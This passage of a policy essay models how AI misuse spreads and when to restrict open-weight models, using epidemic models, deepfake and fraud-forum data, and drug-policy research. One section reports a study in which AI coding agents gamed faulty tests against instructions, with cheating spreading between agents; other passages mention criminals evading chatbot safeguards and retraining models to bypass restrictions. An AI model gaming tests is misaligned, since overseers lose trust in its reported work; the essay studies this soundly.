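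Delay lowers the expected number of successful attacks over any fixed period in proportion to the time attackers lack the capability. Six months without it removes 0.0005 expected successes, whenever those months fall. In the SIR example, by contrast, stopping an epidemic at 1% prevented almost no infections, because they came later instead. Misuse would be postponed in the same way only if blocked attackers saved up their plans and all acted once they got the model.

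Substitutes reduce the benefit. With Commey's exponential waiting times, a restriction of length τ holds an attacker back for (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ years on average. This formula follows from Commey's assumptions but is not in the paper. It gives the following delays:

| Average time to a substitute | Delay from a 6-month restriction | Delay from a 24-month restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 3.0 months |
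| 12.6 months (Commey's baseline) | 4.8 months | 10.7 months |
| No substitute | 6 months | 24 months |

Extending a restriction from six months to two years would hardly affect an attacker who can find a substitute in three months, but someone with no substitute would have to wait the full extra eighteen months.

The people who matter most for biological weapons may be closer to the bottom row. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make such weapons would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, compared with a world where only well-safeguarded closed models can give that help. It puts the expected toll at around 100,000 deaths a year. Covid killed about 30 million people, so an increase of exactly 0.1 points would give only 30,000. The larger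 figure requires an increase nearer 0.3 points, or some possibility of a much worse pandemic. By this estimate, a six-month delay would save 50,000 lives in expectation if nobody had a substitute, although in well over 99% of cases it would save none.

An amateur cannot steal a laboratory's weights, and a state with its own weapons scientists needs them less. The argument from substitutes is therefore strongest for hacking by states and weakest for amateur bioterrorism, where the possible harm is greatest. It applies to amateurs too as soon as any developer publishes a comparable model, because everyone then has a substitute.

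The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. A reader of the essay objected that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage that they do not use. The author agreed that potential attackers are few, but replied that a handful of half-competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low.

Permanent measures may achieve more than delay. According to the essay, removing virology data from a model's training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though terrorists could add the data back. Halving the risk would save as many lives every year as a six-month delay saves once. Better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level, though not from models that can help design new weapons.

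All of this arithmetic assumes that attacks are independent. The essay raises the possibility that an early, heavily publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States. The expected number of attacks would then depend on earlier ones, and preventing the first would be worth more than preventing any later one.

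## Does misuse pass from person to person?

The advice to wait before restricting a model holds only if misuse spreads mainly from person to person. This is hard to establish, because misuse can also rise fast after a release when most people start misusing the model on their own.

### Imitation and its rivals

Misuse often clusters. For example, several boys at one school make sexual deepfakes, or many members of one forum take up the same scam. This looks like contagion, but it can have other causes. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate them with two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, but they may also have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or the bridge may have been collapsing.

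If Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does, he may be imitating Joey. Or they may have become friends because they both like thrills, and each would have jumped without the other. Researchers call this tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. The bridge may also be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. In that case both are reacting to the same event, and neither their friendship nor their tastes matter.

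The boys at the school may likewise have copied one another, become friends because they already had similar attitudes to girls, or seen the same advertisement for an app. Members of a fraud forum may all try a new AI model in the same week because its developer released it that week.

The cause determines what an intervention achieves. Holding Joey back protects Ian only if Ian would have followed him. Arresting one misuser also prevents offences by anyone who would have copied him, but if misusers are merely similar, or all reacted to the same release, the arrest prevents only his own offences.

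### Why an S-shaped curve proves little

When a practice spreads by imitation, the number of people who have taken it up typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But the same curve can arise without imitation.

Suppose 1,000 people might take up a misuse, 10 of them have already started, and nobody stops. Each misuser converts about one other person a month at first, and fewer as the number of people who haven't started shrinks. About 70 people have started after two months, 355 after four, 803 after six and 968 after eight.

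Suppose instead that nobody copies anyone. The tools become steadily easier to use, and each person starts misusing them once they are easy enough for that person. A few people can cope with difficult tools, most need moderately easy ones, and a few need very easy ones. With the right bell-shaped spread of abilities, the totals are again 70, 355, 803 and 968. The two curves are identical, so nobody could tell from monthly totals which process produced them.

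The difference between imitation and people starting independently appears only when someone intervenes. If police permanently stop half of the 70 misusers after two months, the number of new misusers a month falls from 65 to about 32 if misuse spreads by imitation, but stays at 65 if people start independently.

Studies of online campaigns have had the same difficulty. *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017), a paper on petition signatures, notes that researchers have found S-shaped curves in online mobilisation but have struggled to establish what causes them, largely because they had only aggregate data.

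### What friendship data can and cannot settle

More detailed data would record who knew whom and when each person started. Shalizi and Thomas prove that even this is not enough to tell whether a behavior spread between friends if the friends share a trait that researchers cannot observe.

Suppose that a willingness to humiliate others makes a boy more likely to create deepfakes and to befriend boys like himself. If his friend made a deepfake last month, the friend is probably willing to humiliate others. The boy probably is too, since they are friends, so he is more likely to make a deepfake this month. The friend's behaviour predicts the boy's, even if neither influences the other.

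Controlling for the boy's own past behaviour does not solve the problem. Researchers need to observe the traits that drive the behaviour or those that drive the friendship, or make strong assumptions about how the variables are related. Assuming that every relationship is linear is not enough.

The resulting error can be large. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied how Yahoo! Go, a mobile service, spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger in the five months after the service launched in July 2007. Friends were 100% to 500% more likely to adopt it within two days of each other than if adoption dates had been random. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one friend who had adopted it were nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users.

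Aral and colleagues then compared each of these users with someone who was just as likely to have such a friend but had none. They matched people on 46 characteristics, including location, type of phone and browsing habits. The ratio fell from nine to about three. Over the whole period, influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoptions among users with a friend who had adopted the service. This is an upper limit because, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, friends may share other traits that Yahoo did not record.

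The 49.8% figure does not apply to crime, but the study's finding about timing probably matters for misuse. Comparisons that ignored similarity overstated influence most just after the launch, when adopters and their adopter friends were most alike. Such comparisons may therefore be most misleading in the first months after a model's release, when officials would have to decide whether misuse is contagious.

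### A causal test, on AI agents

An experimenter can avoid these problems by controlling who sees what. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with AI agents working on programming problems. Results from AI agents do not show how readily people copy fraud or deepfakes, so the study is useful here only as an example of how to test for contagion.

Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many of its teammates' accepted cheats an agent could see. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when they saw no cheat and 86% when they saw a single one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, the share rose from 17% to 58%. The agents in each comparison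 ran the same model, so differences between the agents could not explain the result.

The study also contains a clear case of common exposure. In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any cheat to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Someone who saw only the finished work might have concluded that the agents copied one another.

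Vaid then placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents had not chosen their neighbours, so homophily could not have produced this pattern.

Researchers can't ethically show deepfake guides to randomly chosen teenagers to see what they do, but they could look for accidents with a similar effect, such as a technical fault that cuts off some members of a forum and not others. If misuse is contagious, the members who lose contact should take up fewer new forms of misuse than those who stay connected.

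### One source or a long chain

Even when people pick up a practice from others, it may not spread like a disease. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) contrasts a televised basketball game, which reaches millions of people directly, with a tweet that reaches millions because users keep passing it on. Only the tweet spreads like an epidemic, with each case causing a few more.

Researchers measure the difference with "structural virality", the average number of steps between two people in a tree showing who got something from whom. If one person sends a file directly to 99 others, the average is 1.98, because most pairs are two steps apart, linked through the sender. If the same 100 people pass the file along a single line, the average is 33.7. Values near 2 indicate a broadcast, and higher values indicate longer chains.

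Goel and colleagues examined about a billion sharing events on Twitter. According to *The Message or the Messenger?*, they found that large cascades took extremely varied forms and mixed the two kinds of spread in different proportions. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommender systems, reports that the correlation between a popular cascade's size and its structural virality was only 0 to 0.2. We can therefore infer very little about how something spread on Twitter from the fact that it became popular.

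Broadcasts were more important on Weibo, a Chinese social network. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that for cascades of fewer than 3,000 posts, median structural virality rose only from 1.967 to 2.258 as the cascades became more popular. In very large cascades, most of the spread came directly from the original source or a few important intermediaries.

Sharing a post takes one click, while learning to commit fraud takes effort, so these figures may not apply to misuse. The distinction between broadcast and person-to-person spread still applies. Suppose that one person uploads a modified model and 5,000 others download it without passing it on. They have all had contact with a misuser, if downloading his files counts as contact, but none of them creates further cases. New misuse then depends on whether the upload is available, rather than on how many people already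 practise it, as in the SIR model. A restriction aimed at a broadcast should come before the source publishes, or as soon afterwards as possible, because waiting for the number of misusers to grow has no advantage.

### Sexual deepfakes

The supply of deepfake models looks more like a broadcast from one source to many people than a chain from person to person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, almost all built to depict a real person. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing image model. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

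Between November 2022 and December 2024, 2,804 accounts uploaded 34,439 of these models, and users downloaded them 14.9 million times. That is an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. One account uploaded 975 models, while about half of the uploaders shared just one. One person may have downloaded many models, but the great majority of users probably downloaded models without uploading any.

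Not all of the models were for sexual images. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. In a closer analysis of about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

The timing of the uploads suggests common exposure. The uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted identifiable people. A release reaches everyone at once, so it can produce a jump like this without any imitation. Uploaders may also have learned from one another afterwards, but Hawkins and colleagues did not test for that.

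*Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report by the American child-protection charity Thorn, provides some evidence on how people start making sexual deepfakes. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and only 24 said they had made sexual deepfakes of someone else. Of these, 71% had learned about the tools through social media and 53% through search engines (they could give more than one answer). With so few respondents, the 71% could easily be wrong by 18 percentage points in either direction.

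The answers are also hard to interpret. "Social media" could mean a friend's post, a stranger's guide or an advertisement. A teenager who found an app through a search engine may have searched for it only because a classmate had described it, so that answer doesn't establish independent uptake. When Thorn asked about motives, some respondents mentioned dares or pressure from friends, while others mentioned curiosity, sexual desire or revenge. A dare is social influence, but it is imitation only if the person who made the dare has also created deepfakes.

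People can find the tools without knowing anyone who misuses them. *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* (Cole, 2025) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, analysed 31 websites for making sexual deepfakes. The sites had received a combined 21 million visits, and simple searches on Google and Bing led to such tools. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* lists app stores as another route.

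The best sign of clustering comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. About 4% had made AI-generated sexual content and knew someone else who had. Another 4% had made it but did not report knowing anyone else who had, and 8% knew someone who had but had not made it themselves. By these figures, about a third of the teenagers who knew someone who had made such content had also made it, compared with roughly 5% of the rest.

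That is a ratio of six or seven to one, but it does not measure imitation. In the Yahoo study, matching reduced the ratio from nine to three, and Common Sense Media did not match its respondents. Makers may also get to know one another by showing each other their images, in which case the misuse comes before the contact. The survey also covered all AI-generated sexual content, including images teenagers made of themselves or of fictional people.

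Dedicated offenders do pass on tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites research from Anglia Ruskin University which found that communities of child abuse offenders retrain models with LoRAs, partly to get around built-in restrictions. The paper also describes wider groups, some of them criminal, that exchange prompts and trade retrained models. A newcomer to such a group can get a working model without building one.

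However, some customers have contact with a misuser without acquiring a skill or tool they could pass on. On one cybercrime forum in 2023, for example, a seller offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for a dollar each, so a buyer would receive only the finished image.

For sexual deepfakes, there is fairly strong evidence that some misusers supply others, but only weak evidence that each new misuser recruits more. A small group of suppliers, easily found apps and the release of better models could explain most of the growth. Imitation may matter more within schools, where dares and shared images are common, but testing this would take a study that follows pupils over time and accounts for similarities between them.

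### Fraud and cybercrime

Criminal forums leave a more detailed record. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja et al., 2026) analyses nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion site on the anonymity network Tor. The communities deal with different stages of fraud, from hacking and stolen payment cards to forged documents and money laundering. The data cover 50,761 accounts and about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026.

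Sundriyal and colleagues searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of chatbots and deepfake tools. Members used them in an average of 1.4 posts or comments a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 29.1 a month afterwards, about 20 times as many. As with Flux, the obvious explanation is that a product became available to everyone at once. AI remained a minor subject, mentioned in only 0.3% of posts and comments over the whole period.

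Communities became interested in AI at different times. The hacking community, which accounted for 62% of the mentions, took up the subject almost immediately. The community devoted to banks first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the one devoted to money laundering after 27 months.

This delay might mean that the idea passed from hackers to other fraudsters. It had a route to spread, since the 8.8% of accounts that were active in at least three stages of fraud wrote 48.4% of all the content, and the communities for stolen cards and for fraud techniques shared three times as many members as would be expected by chance. But Sundriyal and colleagues did not check whether these well-connected members introduced AI to new communities. AI may have become useful for hacking sooner than for laundering money. The later communities produced only eight mentions in total, too few to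 trace a path.

Counting mentions also doesn't measure use, because someone who complains that a chatbot is useless counts as much as someone who has used one to steal.

Hughes and colleagues examined what forum members reported doing. They selected 97,895 discussions relevant to AI, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. They closely analysed 3,203 of these discussions, then extended the study to July 2026.

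Some of what Hughes and colleagues found looks like imitation. Members shared methods for using AI to make money, such as producing e-books, filling websites with text to earn advertising revenue, and running romance scams. They also advised one another on avoiding detection and traded access to chatbot accounts. Discussion of automated articles peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that members had worked out successful methods together and no longer needed to discuss them, but interest might also have faded because the methods stopped making money.

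Other findings support common exposure. Discussions of AI often surged when companies released new products. Forum members began adopting Claude for programming on a large scale in early 2026, about when legitimate businesses did. Many of those who described success with AI coding tools had used them in ordinary jobs or hobby projects, so they could have learned about the tools without any contact with criminals.

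Members also rarely shared prompts for writing malicious software, though they did pass around ways to get past chatbots' safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no thriving community around such prompts, unlike those that have formed around AI images and music. Criminals have a reason not to share a profitable method, since it usually becomes less profitable when rivals copy it. On these forums, people often give away ready-made attack programs only once the programs have become less effective. If the best methods stay secret while they work, imitation will be slower than in the SIR model, where an infected person does not choose whether to pass on a disease.

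AI could also weaken imitation by replacing human teachers. Someone who learns fraud from a chatbot takes it up independently of how many other fraudsters there are. So far this seems uncommon on the forums. Novices got little out of AI coding tools and generally did better with ready-made programs. Many also joined the forums for company and a shared identity as well as instruction. Hughes and colleagues conclude that learning to commit cybercrime is still largely social.

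The data come from forums that anyone can join, so private groups and professional gangs may behave differently. People who succeed also have good reason to keep quiet. Given these limits, there is moderate evidence that people learn fraud and cybercrime from one another, but only weak evidence that imitation explains the rise in their use of AI. This distinction matters because restricting open-weight models might make it harder for an experienced criminal to add AI to an existing scheme, but not affect how newcomers learn the scheme.

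Self-spreading programs are an exception because their spread does not depend on people imitating each other. The epidemic comparison is much more reliable for these programs than for the people who write them.

### Attempts at mass harm

The comparison with mass shootings makes it plausible that one biological or chemical attack could inspire another. But it is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because a shooting takes far less skill and preparation than a biological weapon. The evidence from deepfakes and fraud forums is also of limited use here, because it concerns acts that many people can easily repeat.

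Even a complete record of attempts might not show whether people copy earlier ones. Suppose there would be one attempt a year without copying, and each attempt inspires 0.2 more on average. Over 20 years, copying would add about five attempts to the original 20. But if attempts occur independently, a total of 20 typically varies by four or five through chance alone, and nobody would know how many attempts to expect without copying. The dates could reveal imitators who acted within weeks, but would be much less useful if preparing an attack took years.

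This kind of copying would probably happen through news coverage, without contact between attackers, so it would not count as imitation in the SIR sense. In the example, preventing one attempt would still prevent 1.25 attempts on average, including the first and any it would have inspired directly or indirectly. But the attempts would not grow into an epidemic, because each would have to inspire more than one other.

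## Does misuse die down, and does anything act as immunity?

Even if misuse spreads from person to person, the timing of a restriction may not involve a trade-off between peak and total misuse. In the SIR model, a short restriction works because active misusers give up during it and never start again. Without those two conditions, it is often best to restrict as early as possible, and for some goals the timing makes no difference.

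A few simple models show why. Their figures come from solving the equations with illustrative values, not from misuse data or published results.

### When nobody stops

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model of how people take up new consumer products, such as household appliances. Some buy on their own initiative and others copy people who already have the product. If F is the share of potential users who have started, the model is:

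dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The number p measures independent uptake and q measures imitation. The equation has no term for stopping, so everyone in the pool eventually starts, and no temporary intervention can change the total number who start.

Suppose 10,000 people might take up a misuse, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a month. Uptake is fastest after nine months, when about 4,900 people have started and about 1,050 more are starting each month. A complete restriction freezes F. When the restriction ends, uptake resumes at the same rate as before, so the highest rate is still about 1,050 a month, whether the restriction began after 100 people had started or after 5,000.

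A partial restriction can lower the highest rate of uptake only if it is in force when uptake would otherwise peak. Even with perfect timing, the reduction is small. Halving uptake for six months around the peak lowers the highest rate only to about 960 a month, because uptake is nearly as fast just before the restriction starts and just after it ends.

A complete restriction achieves only delay, which prevents more misuse the earlier the restriction starts. Six months of restriction postpones every remaining person's first misuse by six months. That prevents 59,400 misuser-months if only 100 people have started, compared with 30,000 if 5,000 have started (one misuser-month is one person misusing a model for one month).

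### Slow exits and returns

Adding dropout to the model restores the SIR result only if people drop out quickly compared with the length of the restriction. In an SIR epidemic of misuse with R0 = 2, 80% of the pool eventually takes part if there is no restriction. A three-month restriction that stops all new uptake from the moment misuse peaks lowers this to about 58% if misusers stay active for a month on average. If they stay active for two years on average, it lowers the total only to about 78%, because most of them are still active when the restriction ends. The restriction would then have to last six years to lower the total to 58%.

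People may also stop and then start again. Epidemiologists have a model for diseases that leave no immunity, called SIS because people go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. With time measured in average spells of misuse, it is:

dI/dt = R0 × I(1 − I) − I

The active share I levels off at 1 − 1/R0, which is 50% for R0 = 2. Suppose a restriction begins at that level and stops all new uptake for three average spells. The active share falls to 2.5%, but about five spells after the restriction ends, it is back at 45% and still rising. Starting the restriction earlier delays the rise, but the active share still ends up at 50%.

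Starting early still prevents more misuse here, though the margin is smaller than in the Bass model. With a pool of 10,000 and spells of misuse that last one month, a three-month restriction prevents about 29,900 misuser-months if it starts when 1% of the pool is active, and about 25,200 if it starts at the plateau. The early restriction delays the rise in misuse by nearly six months, because misuse shrinks for three months and then takes about three more to return to its former level.

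### Misusers who start on their own

The SIR argument for waiting also depends on misuse staying down once a restriction has brought it to almost nothing. Independent uptake undermines this assumption. Suppose that R0 is 2, misusers stay active for a month on average, and a restriction has held the total at 50%. Suppose also that, afterwards, 1% of the people who have not yet started do so independently each month.

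That is only 50 people in the first month from a pool of 10,000. But at the herd-immunity threshold each new misuser still recruits almost one other, so each person who starts independently sets off a chain of recruitment. In a numerical solution, the total reaches about 69% of the pool after a year and 77% after two. Misuse would also keep spreading without restrictions, so some of the advantage of restricting remains for a while, but in the long run everyone in the pool starts misusing either way.

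The peak is much less sensitive. During this slow second wave, at most about 2% of the pool is active at once. A restriction timed to reduce the total therefore has a less certain benefit than one timed to reduce the peak, especially since shared exposure to new releases seems to explain much of the growth in deepfakes and in criminals' interest in AI.

Independent uptake can also weaken an early restriction. Di Lauro and colleagues warn that their model may overstate the delay from a very early measure if infections keep arriving from outside the population. The equivalent for misuse would be people learning about a tool from the news or an advertisement while the restriction is in force.

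### Practices that need several contacts

A person can catch a disease from one contact, but may want to see several others do something before trying it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who would have joined after seeing one rioter needs to see two, only the first person riots. Damon Centola and Michael Macy later called behaviour that people adopt only after seeing it in several others a "complex contagion", and argued that risky or unfamiliar behaviour often spreads this way.

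A small change to the SIS model shows what this does to timing. If people need contact with two active misusers, uptake depends on I² instead of I. With a contact rate of 5, chosen for illustration, the equation is:

dI/dt = 5I²(1 − I) − I

The active share stops changing when 5I(1 − I) = 1, at 27.6% and 72.4%. Below 27.6%, people give up faster than others join, and misuse dies out on its own. Above 27.6%, the active share settles at 72.4%.

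A temporary restriction can then have a permanent effect if it pushes misuse below the lower figure. Suppose misusers stay active for six months on average. A complete restriction has to last a little over two months if it starts when 40% of the pool is active, but almost six months if it starts at the plateau. A three-month restriction would therefore end the misuse in the first case but only interrupt it in the second, so acting early lowers both the peak and the total.

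In this model, misuse can't grow from a handful of cases. Something else has to push it past 27.6%, such as a burst of people starting independently after a developer releases a new AI model. If a restriction before release kept that first burst small, misuse might never become established. How many contacts people need before they misuse AI is an open question. Reinforcement probably matters more for joining a fraud scheme, which is risky and takes some learning, than for trying an app that removes clothes from a photograph.

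### When R0 changes during the delay

The examples so far keep R0 fixed, but it can change while a restriction is in force. It falls if banks improve their checks or owners patch their machines, and rises if AI models become easier to use or cheaper to run.

The next table uses the SIR model again. R0 is 2 until the restriction starts. The restriction stops all new uptake until almost nobody is active, and R0 then takes the value in the first column. Each cell gives the highest prevalence over the whole epidemic and the epidemic's total size.

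| R0 after the restriction | Restriction starts with the first cases | Starts at 17% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.3% peak, 58% total | 7.7% peak, 47% total | 15.3% peak, 50% total |
| 2 | 15.3% peak, 80% total | 7.7% peak, 73% total | 15.3% peak, 50% total |
| 3 | 30% peak, 94% total | 19.3% peak, 91% total | 15.3% peak, 79% total |

If R0 falls to 1.5, the trade-off almost disappears. Starting at 17% gives the smallest total of the three and nearly the lowest peak, and starting with the first cases is no longer wasted effort.

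If the reproduction number rises from 2 to 3, the earliest restriction does harm. It delays the epidemic until misuse spreads more easily, so 94% of the pool takes part, compared with 80% in an unrestricted wave that finishes before the rise. The late restriction also works less well, because the herd-immunity threshold rises from 50% to 67% and a second wave begins.

Every total in the top row is lower than every total in the bottom row, so whether R0 rises or falls can matter more than the starting date. For hacking, R0 could do either. Defenders with early access repair flaws, but each new open-weight model gives attackers a better tool, and novices on criminal forums, who so far get little out of AI coding tools, may find later ones easier to use.

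### Patches, detection and arrest

Someone could stop misusing AI, or a target could stop being susceptible, for several reasons, which differ in how long the protection lasts.

Patches come closest to immunity in the medical sense, though Project Glasswing showed how slowly they can arrive. The SIR model roughly fits a single flaw, since patched machines stay protected, but a steady stream of new flaws is closer to the SIS model, because each discovery makes patched machines vulnerable again.

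Detection acts on the misuser instead of the target, and it lowers R0 by shortening the time people remain active. If it cut the average misuser's active period by a quarter, R0 would fall from 2 to 1.5, as in the top row of the table. But developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use them, so someone else has to notice the output and report it, and investigators then have to act on the report. A banned user can also open another account, which makes him susceptible again rather than immune.

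The best measurements of how much arrests slow a socially spread behaviour come from illegal drugs. The number of Americans locked up for drug offences rose elevenfold between 1980 and 2002, according to *Reorienting U.S. Drug Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology. Cocaine and heroin prices, adjusted for purity, fell by 80%, although tougher enforcement should have made drugs more expensive and harder to find. Throughout a 25-year period, about half of high-school seniors said they could get cocaine.

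Prices might have fallen even further without the arrests. The article cites an estimate by Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt that harsher punishment between 1985 and 1995 made cocaine 5% to 15% more expensive. That is a small effect for a policy that cost an extra $6 billion a year in imprisonment alone. Most of the prisoners had some part in distribution, and other sellers replaced them. According to the article, most of the prisoners would probably return to drugs and crime after release.

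Whether arrests would do more against AI misuse probably depends on whether someone else would replace the offender. If a seller of fake nudes is arrested, a rival can serve the same customers, but a teenager who makes deepfakes of a classmate has no customers for anyone to take over.

### Lost interest and relapse

Many people stop using drugs without pressure from the police. Most Americans who try drugs use them only a few times, and the typical user who continues is an occasional marijuana smoker who quits in his twenties. If most makers of sexual deepfakes are curious teenagers who lose interest after a few attempts, a restriction of a few months could outlast their interest.

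Dependent users behave very differently. Issues in Science and Technology describes a study that followed 581 male heroin addicts for 33 years after they entered a Californian programme in the early 1960s. Nearly half had died by the end. Of the 242 survivors interviewed, 40% had used heroin in the past year. Most people who enter treatment drop out, and more than half of those who complete it relapse within five years.

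The number of people starting a drug can therefore fall much faster than the number using it. New cocaine use peaked around 1980 and fell by about 80% or more during the decade, but the number of dependent users kept rising until about 1988. The number of Americans dependent on cocaine, heroin or methamphetamine then fell by only a quarter, from roughly 5.1 million in 1988 to 3.8 million in 2000, or a little over 2% a year. A short halt in new drug use would hardly have reduced this population before the halt ended.

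Addiction explains much of this persistence, and AI misuse is not physically addictive, but money might have a similar effect. A professional fraudster whose scheme still pays has little reason to stop during a three-month restriction on new downloads, particularly if he keeps his copy of the model.

The figures on AI misuse itself give little indication of how long people stay active. Neither the forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues studied nor the IWF's counts of abuse images show how many people stopped or returned. To measure dropout, researchers would have to follow the same accounts or offenders for several years.

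### Public wariness

Drug epidemics seem to end partly because people learn to avoid the drug. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* divides them into four phases: incubation in a small group, expansion, plateau and decline. The heroin era's incubation took place in the jazz scene, for example, and the crack era's in after-hours clubs used by inner-city dealers.

A drug's bad reputation can give lasting protection against new epidemics. Issues in Science and Technology calls it "a great protective factor, though presumably not eternal". Large falls in cocaine and heroin prices led more people to try the drugs but did not set off new epidemics. New heroin use fell by about half during the 1970s and stayed low until the mid-1990s.

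Governments have had much less success creating wariness deliberately. The most common school programmes have never shown an effect in rigorous evaluations. Even the best programmes reduce drug use by amounts that mostly fade by the end of high school, and projections put the drop in lifetime use below 10%. Evaluations of a prominent federal media campaign suggested it had no effect on use. *Modeling the Dynamics of Drug Spreading in China* accordingly drops the assumption that education can make people permanently immune to drugs, calling it unrealistic.

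This is also difficult to apply to AI because drugs visibly harm the people who use them, which gives others a selfish reason not to start. Most of the harm from deepfakes and fraud falls on victims, so a growing number of misusers need not deter others from joining them, and could even make the practice look normal. For fraud, the wariness of potential victims is what matters. They may learn not to trust a familiar voice on the phone, which would lower fraudsters' returns, but they would have to learn again if fraudsters switched to a new kind of scam.

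### Models of drug epidemics

Researchers have used epidemic models to decide when to act against cocaine, so drug policy is the nearest precedent for timing measures against a behaviour that spreads socially. Behrens and Tragler (2001) review a family of these models for the United States.

The basic version of the model separates light users from heavy users, who take cocaine at least once a week and consume about seven times as much. Most new users start through a friend or sibling. Light users attract new users because they seem to enjoy the drug without much harm, while heavy users put people off. A few people, called "innovators" after a term from research on new products, start on their own. The modellers tried about 60 formulas for combining these influences and kept one of the five that best matched the number of new users from 1970 to 1991. The resulting model reproduced the course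 of the epidemic fairly well, although the real peak in light use was higher and sharper.

These models treat the number of non-users as constant because it is so much larger than the number of users. Unlike in SIR, the supply of susceptible people therefore never runs low, and there is no herd-immunity threshold. Growth slows and the epidemic ends because cocaine's reputation gets worse as heavy users become more numerous relative to light ones.

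Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (2000), in *Optimal Control of Drug Epidemics*, looked for the spending on prevention and treatment that would minimise the total cost to society, including the cost of the programmes. They found that prevention works best at the beginning, when there are few heavy users, and treatment works best later. It pays to spend heavily on both only for a brief period. Total costs rise dramatically if control starts late. Even a crude policy that never changes how the budget is divided does better than doing nothing.

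This shows that the case for waiting depends on the supply of susceptible people running out. If the pool of potential misusers is large, or keeps growing as models become easier to use, the cocaine models may be the better guide. They do not refute the SIR timing result, which concerns measures that must soon end, because governments can keep prevention and treatment going for decades.

*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control* uses a related model to compare treatment with enforcement. If more users lead to more new users and control begins early, it recommends very large efforts on both to cut the epidemic short. If control begins later, the best policy is only to moderate the growth, at first mainly through enforcement. Jonathan Caulkins, one of the researchers, explained in INFORMS's *DRUG WAR STRATEGY* (2001) that an epidemic can pass the point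 where eradication is the best policy "very quickly". Behrens and Tragler see a political obstacle to the early effort, because the public would probably not accept enormous spending per user on a problem that is hardly visible.

The models also showed, as did *A Dynamic Model of Drug Initiation* (Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues, 2000), that treating heavy users early could increase drug use in the long run, because it hides the dangers that deter others. The modellers traced this to an unrealistic assumption, that people forget a heavy user's experience the moment he stops or dies. When they added a memory of past heavy use that fades gradually, treatment was no longer counterproductive as long as society preserved that memory, and prevention became worthwhile throughout the epidemic.

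The faster people forget, the more likely a new generation is to restart the epidemic. Deterrence that fades gives temporary immunity at best, so it would support waiting only if the memory lasted much longer than the restriction. For AI misuse, people would have to remember arrests or failed schemes, since misusers rarely suffer from the misuse itself.

Behrens and Tragler suggest that their most refined model, in which reputation depends on how many years people have spent in heavy use, might apply to other delinquent behaviour in which existing offenders draw in new ones. Fitting it to AI misuse would require yearly counts of people who start, escalate and stop. For cocaine, these counts came from household surveys and two decades of data on new users.

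The right time to intervene can differ by place. The crack epidemic may have begun in 1982 in Los Angeles but not until 1988 in Chicago, and in each city the number of new users peaked within about two years. A short national measure could not have been well timed for both cities. Similarly, Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine communities and found that a simultaneous intervention did not suit all of them.

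### The forecast that Facebook would die out

Anyone who waits to act until the moment that would most reduce total misuse has to predict whether misuse will peak and when. Facebook is an example of how such predictions can be wrong.

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network as infection and leaving it as recovery. They doubted that users leave after a typical period, as patients recover from a disease, and assumed instead that people leave because others have left. Recovery in their model therefore requires contact with someone who has already recovered. In the notation used earlier, the new equations are:

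dI/dt = βSI − νIR

dR/dt = νIR

Here ν (nu) measures how readily leaving spreads. The researchers used weekly Google searches for "MySpace" as a proxy for its users. The new model fitted the network's rise and fall with 75% less squared error than SIR did.

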